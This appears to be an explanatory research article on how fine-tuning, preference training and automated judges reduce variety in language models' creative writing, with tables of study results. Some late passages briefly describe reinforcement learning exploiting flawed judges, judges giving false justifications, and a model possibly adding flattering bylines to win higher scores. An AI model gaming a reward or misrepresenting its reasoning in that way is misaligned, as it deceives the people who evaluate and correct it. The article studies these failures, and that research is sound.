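A model trained to predict people's choices would save them time. But pooling everyone's choices into one reward model would average their separate paths together again and remove Picbreeder's main advantage over the Living Image Project.

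### Writing with a finished model

Someone who asks a chatbot for story ideas is in the loop as well, since they decide what to use. The best-known early experiment on whether this preserves variety is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without help, another could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help:

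| Compared with writing alone | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

("Usefulness" here means that a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book.)

The individual stories got better while the collection became less varied. Similarity rose modestly, by about a tenth of the range found among stories written without help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories. A Picbreeder user who noticed too many faces on the site could evolve something else, but these writers couldn't see one another's work, so they had no way to know that their stories were becoming more alike.

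The benefits went mainly to writers who were less creative, as judged by a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas available, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed.

Later studies mostly agree that work made with AI is less varied. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference paper on de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis of 19 studies, reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation, across 61 measurements. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, then about 59% of the time, a randomly chosen work made with AI would be more similar to its peers than one made without AI would be to its own. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

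In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer compare this uniformity to fixation, the long-known tendency of people who have seen an example to stay close to it. They also found a small increase in similarity among essays and artworks from outside the laboratory, and signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. That last result comes from only a few studies, but if it holds up, it weakens the case for relying on human choice, because the people choosing would themselves have more similar ideas.

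Most of this evidence compares AI with no help at all, so it can't show whether a human partner would also make people's ideas more alike. For a fairer comparison, *Creative or Uncreative Partner* randomly assigned people to work with another person or with an AI, both on short stories and on the alternative uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), which also studies both kinds of pair, participants who said they left more of the thinking to their partner had less original ideas, but only when the partner was human. So relying on a partner can be a problem even without AI, although this result concerns the originality of individual ideas, not how similar ideas are across a population.

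### When the model only edits

A writer might come up with every idea and use a model only to polish the wording. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, an analysis of more than 880,000 texts that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release.

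The models barely changed the meaning of the texts they rewrote, with 87% of all similarity scores between original and rewritten versions above 0.95. But the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the source of the texts. The rewriting also removed some clues about the writers, making programs that infer personal characteristics from writing six percentage points less accurate on average, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher.

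Nobody in this experiment could reject an edit, so it measures what the models do by themselves. Sourati and colleagues studied what happens when people decide what to keep, by tracking Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts from 2018 onwards. Variance in complexity fell in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On Reddit and in the abstracts, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI also helped predict later changes in variance.

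This part of the evidence is weaker. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, although it fell faster afterwards. For the news articles, AI use didn't significantly predict the change. The Reddit prediction used the previous 20 months of a series only 83 months long, which leaves little data to estimate so many effects. The detector also doesn't distinguish a writer who accepted a few edits from one who posted an entirely model-written story.

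### People's choices and the model's suggestions

Picbreeder and the writing experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about whether human choice preserves variety, but their participants chose from different kinds of proposals. Picbreeder's came from random changes, which were not biased toward faces or skulls, while Doshi and Hauser's writers got theirs from a single model.

| | Random proposals | A language model's proposals |
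|---|---|---|
| People choose | Picbreeder's pictures varied widely | Stories were somewhat more alike than without the model |
| A model chooses | Earle and colleagues found many near-copies | Stories by models alone were much more alike than people's |

(The studies used different media and measures, so only the direction of the differences is comparable. The last cell refers to Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of machine and human stories.)

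People who choose among a model's suggestions can't pick ideas it didn't suggest. Suppose a model proposes a lighthouse story 80% of the time, and a writer who dislikes lighthouses asks for two ideas. Both will be about lighthouses 64% of the time, and if the writer asks for five, all five will be about lighthouses 33% of the time. The writer can ignore them and invent something, but people tend to stay near what they are shown. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average. Their stories were about 5% closer to the first idea they received than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen idea.

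A collection of stories narrows when writers follow suggestions that resemble one another. If GPT-4 had given every writer a completely different idea, following it could have pushed their stories further apart. Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a deck of creative prompt cards. Both groups received suggestions, but the ideas of different ChatGPT users were more alike than those of different card users, which fits this account.

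Suggestions can also push everyone in a particular direction. Neuroscience News' *AI Writing Tools May Erase Cultural Nuances* describes a study in which AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles, even though these writers, too, could have declined them.

Developers could therefore keep people in charge and still get more variety by having the model offer a wider range of ideas. Albalak and colleagues' trained advice widened the range for the models they tested, but their experiment had no human writers, so it doesn't show whether people would use the wider range or still take the first idea that seemed good enough.

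## Does the narrowing come from the reward, the preferences or the training data?

When a chatbot suggests a lighthouse story to every writer who asks, there are several possible causes. The people who compared outputs during training may have preferred familiar stories. The training objective may have turned a slight preference into an overwhelming one. Or the model may have learned to suggest lighthouses from its fine-tuning data.

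Each cause needs a different remedy. A better judge can't bring back kinds of stories that the model stopped writing before anyone judged its output, and more varied examples won't help much if later training pushes the model back towards the kind of story it already writes most often.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, blame the raters. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. If raters do the same with a model's outputs, the reward contains an extra term:

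r(y) = true quality(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The probability of a text under the base model stands in for its familiarity, because a base model gives high probability to the sort of text that was common in its pretraining data. α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(true quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

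Training raises the odds between two equally good stories to the power γ. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the odds don't change. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7, so odds of 2 to 1 become 2^6.7, or about 104 to 1, and odds of 10 to 1 become about 5 million to 1. Typicality bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most on creative tasks, where many answers are about equally good.

The formula also makes it hard to blame only the raters or only the objective, because the amount of narrowing depends on α divided by β. If β were 1, the same raters would turn a 2 to 1 ratio into only 3 to 1.

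The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. An answer that was more probable by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly smaller estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

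This is good evidence of a bias, but the 104 to 1 figure is only an illustration. The raters were judging helpfulness and may judge fiction differently. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so α may include some credit that predictable answers deserve.

The units also don't match, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. To correct for this, α must be divided by the text's length in tokens. For a 20-token joke, γ then falls from 6.7 to about 1.3, and odds of 2 to 1 become only 2.4 to 1. For a 500-token story, the odds hardly change.

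The bias matters more if it favours a whole kind of story. An odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.42, or about 0.35. If lighthouse stories were consistently one standard deviation more predictable per token than other stories, that gap would raise their odds about 33-fold with β at 0.1.

In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence because the pairs weren't matched for quality and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

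Raters can't be the only cause, since models also narrow when nobody rates anything, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the same effect in a simulation small enough to compute every probability exactly. Its remedy gives rarer correct answers more weight than usual in each update. For two correct answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, an even mix of the usual weights and equal weights gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

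### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that does not change the training. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, and can ask for only unlikely ones. They reason that a repetitive model usually gives its most probable answer, which depends on the request. When asked for a joke about coffee, the model's most probable reply is one particular joke, but when asked for five, it is a list of five different jokes.

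In one example, the model had to continue a story that began "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's home. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

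| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities seems to have helped as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

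Probabilities are more clearly useful when the goal is to match a particular distribution. When asked to name US states, GPT-4.1 gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.14. The divergence was 0.44 for plain lists, because they gave every state equal weight, and 0.54 for repeated requests for a single state.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the base model's variety the method recovers. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write poems, and measured how far apart the poems were in meaning:

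| Stage | One poem per request | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 20.8% | About 30% |
| After preference training | 10.8% | About 30% |

After preference training, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity and single requests kept 23.8%. (The preference training was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.)

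These results count against the view that raters are the main cause of the narrowing. Diversity fell by 34.6 points in total, and 24.6 of those points (71%) were lost during fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any preference data. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't identify the cause either, because asking for a list should help regardless of what made the single answers repetitive.

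### Following one model family through its training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage at which variety disappears. They ran 15 tasks on 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, the small open model that Thennal D K and Hatzel also used. For each prompt, they generated 16 outputs and measured how much these differed in meaning, wording and logic.

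Olmo's developers had trained the same base model in different ways. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

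These are the average changes in diversity of meaning, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's first figure combines a loss and a recovery. Its training started from the Think model that had already lost 62 points, and further fine-tuning on more varied examples restored some of them. Preference training then had more variety to remove than in the Think line, and it removed more.

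On stories, the losses were larger. A language model also compared each version's stories with the base model's:

| Version | Difference in meaning | Effective number of different stories out of 16 | Variety of wording (0–1) | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, fine-tuned | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
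| Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| Six RL-Zero models | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

The trained models told more similar stories than the base model did, but with more varied wording. A developer who counted only distinct word sequences would conclude that post-training had made the model far more varied. The base model may have scored low on wording partly because it repeated its own phrases.

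As with Tulu's poems, most of the loss came before preference training. On stories, fine-tuning accounts for 88% of the total drop in diversity of meaning in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line.

Some of the lost variety may have been worthless, though. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among correct ones. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on a programming test called HumanEval. They had no such check for stories. The base model's 6.9 different stories may include several that nobody would want to read, so the drop to 2.6 probably overstates the loss of good ones.

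### What the 93% leaves open

For creative writing, the RL-Zero result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless and that the earlier stages cause the narrowing. The rewards in those runs were for mathematics, code, following instructions and general tasks, not creative writing. The models' stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, so the training apparently didn't make them better writers, and it isn't surprising that the range of their stories stayed the same too.

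The outputs sometimes became clearly narrower where the reward did apply. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school maths problems.

One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, raised its first-try success on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its outputs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied (0.071 against 0.123). The base model's figure is unreliable because it solved so few problems. Even so, a successful run with a creative reward could well show the same pattern, with less variety among the good stories than the average across all stories suggests.

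These runs also had no KL penalty, so they don't test GX-Chen and colleagues' prediction about the usual penalised objective.

The study also doesn't rule out the raters as a cause of the narrowing. In the Instruct line, GPT models judged some of the preference pairs, so those pairs are a poor test of human taste. The fine-tuning examples came largely from models that had themselves been post-trained. If raters or rewards had already narrowed those models, Olmo could have inherited the narrowing by imitation, and the loss would look like an effect of the training data.

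### What fine-tuning copies

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's habit to particular training examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern of Elias and his lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If those stories are the cause, a developer could fix the pattern more directly by removing or rewriting them than by improving the reward model.

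Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model repetitive, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with their training data by how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two answers in the data match

If people split evenly between two answers, two people picked at random agree half the time. If a model splits 90–10, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the ratio of its match rate to theirs is 1.64. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the data, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

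The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 when given enough examples. The researchers then repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, comparing solutions by structural similarity instead of exact matches. Some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the variety in the data.

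So a model that learns from two teachers should end up about as varied as those teachers, and one that learns from thousands of writers could be much more varied. Surveys and programs are very different from fiction, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's results fit this account, since their models' stories became more varied after exposure to 150 books.

Even in the Olmo study, the training data explains only part of the narrowing. Think and Instruct learned from different examples and lost their variety at different stages, but ended up about equally repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data had more effect on when variety disappeared than on how much remained, and that keeping more of it probably also requires changing the training algorithm.

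The training stage that reduces diversity most also differs between models, so there may be no general answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it.

### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues say that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the training. Zhang and colleagues recovered two thirds of a base model's diversity with a prompt. The two studies tested different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

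The only change Karouzos and colleagues made after training was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This barely affected the variety of most answers. On stories, it raised the difference in meaning between them from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's 0.540. Turning off reasoning therefore doesn't restore variety, but the result doesn't rule out that a prompt could, since they didn't try asking for several stories at once.

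A model that writes a list can avoid repeating itself because its earlier answers are in its context, whereas a model that answers 16 separate requests has no access to its other answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the underlying sampling failure to post-training. An instruction-tuned model might correctly give the probability that a fair coin lands heads as one half, yet answer "heads" every time someone asks it to flip the coin.

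*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model favours one kind of answer when the prompt doesn't specify one, from steerability loss, where it can no longer give other kinds even when asked. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss.

Researchers trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, then tested whether the models could still take the other side when told to. The models' default views shifted very early in training, and their steerability, or ability to take the requested side, declined more gradually. Both effects grew with further training or a weaker constraint keeping the model near its starting point. Most failures happened because the model no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view. In only a few cases, the model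 recognised the answer but didn't give it. Training the models just to recognise the two views restored much of their steerability and left the new default mostly in place.

The Tulu poems fit this distinction. Preference training cut the variety of single answers from 20.8% to 10.8%, but variety under verbalized sampling stayed at about 30%. A user who asked for a list could apparently still get the poems that disappeared at that stage. Verbalized sampling didn't reverse the drop from 45.4% to about 30%, which had already happened by the end of fine-tuning. A different prompt might recover more of the missing variety, or some of it might be bad poetry that isn't worth recovering.

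These measurements also concern general meaning, so they don't rule out the shared plots that Thennal D K and Hatzel found even when models were told to differ.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the raters' effect from that of the training objective, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same creative-writing prompts, with the same type of reward model, and change only the preference data or only the objective. None of the studies above does this.

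*Writing-Zero* (2025) applied reinforcement learning with a creative-writing reward directly to Qwen3-32B-Base, without fine-tuning it on examples first. The resulting writing was comparable in quality to that of models trained in the usual order, which suggests that this kind of run, missing from the Olmo study, is feasible.

Half the copies would learn from ordinary comparisons of stories, and half from comparisons corrected for typicality. Researchers could make the correction by estimating α on the stories themselves and subtracting α · log π_ref from the reward, or by asking raters to compare only stories with about the same probability under the base model. Within each half, some copies would train with a low β and others with a high β.

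Suppose a familiar story starts out twice as likely as a fresher one and is truly better by 0.1. With Zhang and colleagues' formula and α at 0.57, perfect training would give these odds in favour of the familiar story:

| | Ordinary comparisons | Corrected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | About 280 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| β = 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

The experiment would test the pattern rather than the exact numbers, which have the same problem with text length as before. If typicality bias causes most of the narrowing, correcting the comparisons should restore variety even at a low β. If the corrected models are just as repetitive, the objective is the more likely cause, either because it magnifies real differences in quality or because training reinforces common outputs. MARA would be a poor choice for the alternative objective because it replaces all the scores above its threshold,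 which would also erase the raters' bias.

The same four conditions could then start from models fine-tuned on examples from either two teacher models or many human writers. This would show whether fine-tuning on a narrow range of examples limits what even an unbiased reward can achieve.

The trained models would have to write clearly better stories than the base model, or the result would be as ambiguous as RL-Zero's. Readers would also need to rate the stories, so that the researchers could compare variety among stories of similar quality. The researchers should also ask each model both for single stories, in separate requests, and for a list of stories. A model that repeats itself only across the separate requests has a narrow default but can still write something else.

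## Can an automated judge recognise creative value?

The experiment above needs readers to rate the stories, but reinforcement learning usually uses a reward model or an automated judge instead. How well this works depends on how closely automated ratings of creative work match human ratings, and people often disagree with each other.

### How far experts agree

Psychologists often measure the creativity of a piece of work by consensual assessment, which needs no definition of creativity. Teresa Amabile introduced the technique in 1982. As Cseh and Jeffries explain in *A scattered CAT*, she argued that experts in a field share an unspoken sense of what is creative in it, so researchers can rely on their consensus. Her rules, according to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, require experts to work independently, see the works in random order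 and rate them against each other instead of against a fixed standard.

Researchers often report the reliability of the panel's average rating, which is higher than the agreement between two experts. If any two experts' ratings have a correlation of r, the average of k experts has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Measuring creative imagery abilities*, four trained judges rated the originality of drawings. The average correlation between judges was 0.70, which implies a reliability of 0.90 for the panel as a whole. The study reports the panel figure.

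The formula can also estimate the correlation between two individual experts from a panel's reliability. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, three expert players rated solutions to chess problems. The panel's reliability was 0.897 for correctness but only 0.627 for originality, the lowest of the six qualities they rated. These figures imply a correlation between two individual experts of about 0.74 for correctness and 0.36 for originality. Agreement was much lower in *Relationships among creativity indices*, where five experts rated students' haiku with a panel reliability below 0.20, so low that the researchers left the ratings out of their analysis.

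Agreement also seems to be lowest for the most original works. University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes five studies by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot. In one, they analysed 523 evaluations that industry insiders, connoisseurs and critics gave of films at the Sundance festival, and found that opinions varied more about the more novel films. They found the same with business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. They attribute this to people having fewer shared reference points for something new, so each person relies more on their own knowledge and tastes.

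This is a problem for any judge that learns to predict average ratings, because work that nobody minds, like the grey landscape in the earlier example, can get a higher average than work that half the experts love. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats such disagreement as a real feature of creative evaluation rather than noise.

An average of people's preferences may not represent most of those people. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on a site that compares language models. Rankings fitted to each person's own votes had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different rating method gave 0.43, so part of the apparent disagreement probably comes from how hard it is to estimate one person's taste from a few votes.

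### Choosing between competent texts

Reward models do well on tests where one answer contains an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance Seed and the M-A-P research community, introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test them when neither answer contains one. Twenty language models responded to requests for fiction, poetry, scripts, advertisements and other kinds of writing. The researchers removed texts with serious errors, and trained raters scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers then assembled 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in which both texts were correct and similar in length.

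These are the shares of pairs in which each judge chose the text that the raters preferred:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Fourteen language models without special training | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

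Scalar reward models return only a score, while generative ones write an analysis first. The scalar models averaged 52.7% and the untrained language models 53.9%, barely better than guessing. (Two scalar models have almost identical English results, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out changes the average by less than a point.)

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning, but the 81.8% it bases this on comes from a single model. The other two generative models also reason before they choose, and scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. In English, the best scalar model did as well as the better of these two. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, found the reverse pattern. One scalar model did slightly better on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative one did worse (62.4% against 65.7%).

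The averages also hide cases where judges disagree with people more often than they agree. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 language models chose the raters' preferred text less than half the time, and three chose it only 17.4% of the time. Training a model with such a judge would push it towards scripts that people liked less. Judging from the percentages, though, there were probably only about 23 pairs of scripts, so a few unusual pairs could account for much of this.

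Matching for length was fairly loose. In English, the standard deviation of length was three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones, so length may still have given judges a clue.

A more important limit is that the benchmark only includes pairs where at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the right answers more trustworthy, but it removes many of the works that divide readers. A judge could therefore score 100% on the benchmark and still be useless for such works, which include many of the most novel ones if Johnson and Proudfoot are right.

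### Results from newer models

The language models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones seem to be better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance, without knowing which system had produced each one. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and weaker models agreed with them less, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

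So Astra's scores matched the experts' about as well as another expert's would. If experts' scores combine a shared opinion with independent personal differences, a perfect judge of that shared opinion would correlate more strongly with each expert, at √0.57, or about 0.75.

Other results are in a similar range. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which research proposal was more original in 43 of 60 cases. For *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had three trained people and six inexpensive language models rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Individual models' ratings correlated with the human average at 0.41 to 0.52.

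Averaging the six models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings, no better than the best single model. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, as it does for a panel of experts. If the models' scores were equally spread, these figures imply that the models' ratings correlated at about 0.8 with each other, much more than with people's. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five language models agreed moderately about novelty (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could share errors.

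None of these newer tests used stories, and a research proposal gives a judge more facts to check than a story does.

### Does training give judges a taste for predictable writing?

Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, a judge built on that model would reward the narrowing that reward designers are trying to prevent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through fine-tuning on examples, preference training and, for OLMo-2 only, a final stage of reinforcement learning.

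Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's surprise as the average −log(probability) per token under another model. When measured with a base model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising after post-training than before, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had each judge complete a sentence that began "The more creative response is Response" and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B". They showed every pair in both orders and repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative". For each judge, they fitted

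probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge tends to choose the more predictable story. For "better", b fell from −0.057 in the OLMo-2 base model to −0.069 in the final model. Two stories in a typical pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so this change would make the judge only half a percentage point more likely to choose the predictable one. Zephyr's b rose from +0.024 to +0.076, which is a shift away from predictable writing.

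With only ten prompts, the estimates are imprecise. The upper 95% bounds on the shift towards predictable stories are 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the widest pairs. The OLMo-2 base model's preference was only about 2.5 points, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

Every pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so a judge that favoured unpredictable stories would be hard to distinguish from one that favoured stories by better-trained models. The researchers tried to build fairer pairs from a single version of Zephyr, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent. One described a river that hadn't existed for centuries and then raised the question of why it was missing from the map. It is therefore still unknown whether judges prefer predictable stories when quality is equal.

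A simpler check gave a more alarming result. The researchers paired stories with copies whose words were in random order and recorded how often each judge chose the real story:

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
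| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after preference training | 40% | 98% |

Most of the judges that failed usually answered "A" whichever story came first, but the fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual". That definition omits the requirement that creative work also have value, which excludes what Kant called original nonsense.

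On pairs of real stories, the same model's choices looked varied and sometimes sensible, so a benchmark made only of real stories could miss the fault. Reinforcement learning might still exploit it, because it reinforces any text that scores well, including text that no benchmark contains. Asking for the "better" story avoids this failure, but may reward polish more than originality. That wording also didn't help the judges detect stories that answered a different prompt, which they did only 50% to 70% of the time.

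These models are small by current standards, and larger judges may well apply the word "creative" correctly. Developers can test this with the scrambled-text check, which is easy to run.

### A preference for AI style

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a clearer bias in a larger judge. They collected 100 human-written stories from Reddit and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

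People rated human and AI stories nearly the same for creativity, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27. Llama scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, compared with an average of 4.90 for human stories. If such a judge were used as a reward for GRPO, it would often provide no training signal, because the stories being compared would all get the same score.

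Among the human-written stories, Llama's creativity rankings had a correlation of 0.23 with people's, and its surprise rankings 0.01. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration (how much detail a story contained), whereas people's did so with novelty, surprise and value.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings. Each story had only about two ratings, from a mix of experts and laypeople, so the averages were noisy. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian for them, which may have hidden some of the difference in style. The researchers also tested only one judge. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4o tended to score model texts above human ones, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human ratings more closely, so the bias probably differs between judges.

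This result doesn't contradict Nik Khah and Bahreini's. They asked whether post-training increases a preference for predictable writing, while Tutone and colleagues compared human and AI stories using a single, already trained judge. A judge could also score AI writing highly for its detail and polish, regardless of how predictable each word is. But predictability may matter here too, because Llama gave lower originality and novelty scores to stories that were harder for it to predict.

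### Labels and attractive faces

Telling a judge who wrote a text produces a bias in the opposite direction. In an experiment first posted in October 2025, Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many different styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each and asked 556 people and 13 language models which version fitted the style better. These are the shares that chose GPT-4's version:

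| Who chose | No labels | Correct labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin compared the reasons models gave for their choices before and after a swap. When both of a model's explanations discussed how well the texts followed a rule, the model switched which text it favoured on that point 30% of the time. One exercise was to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version used it nine times, yet one model praised that version for "effectively omitting" the letter.

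That finding also weakens the case for generative reward models, since an explanation can sound reasonable and still depend on something irrelevant. Hiding the author's name easily removes the bias, but a developer would also need to check that the trained model doesn't start adding flattering bylines to its stories.

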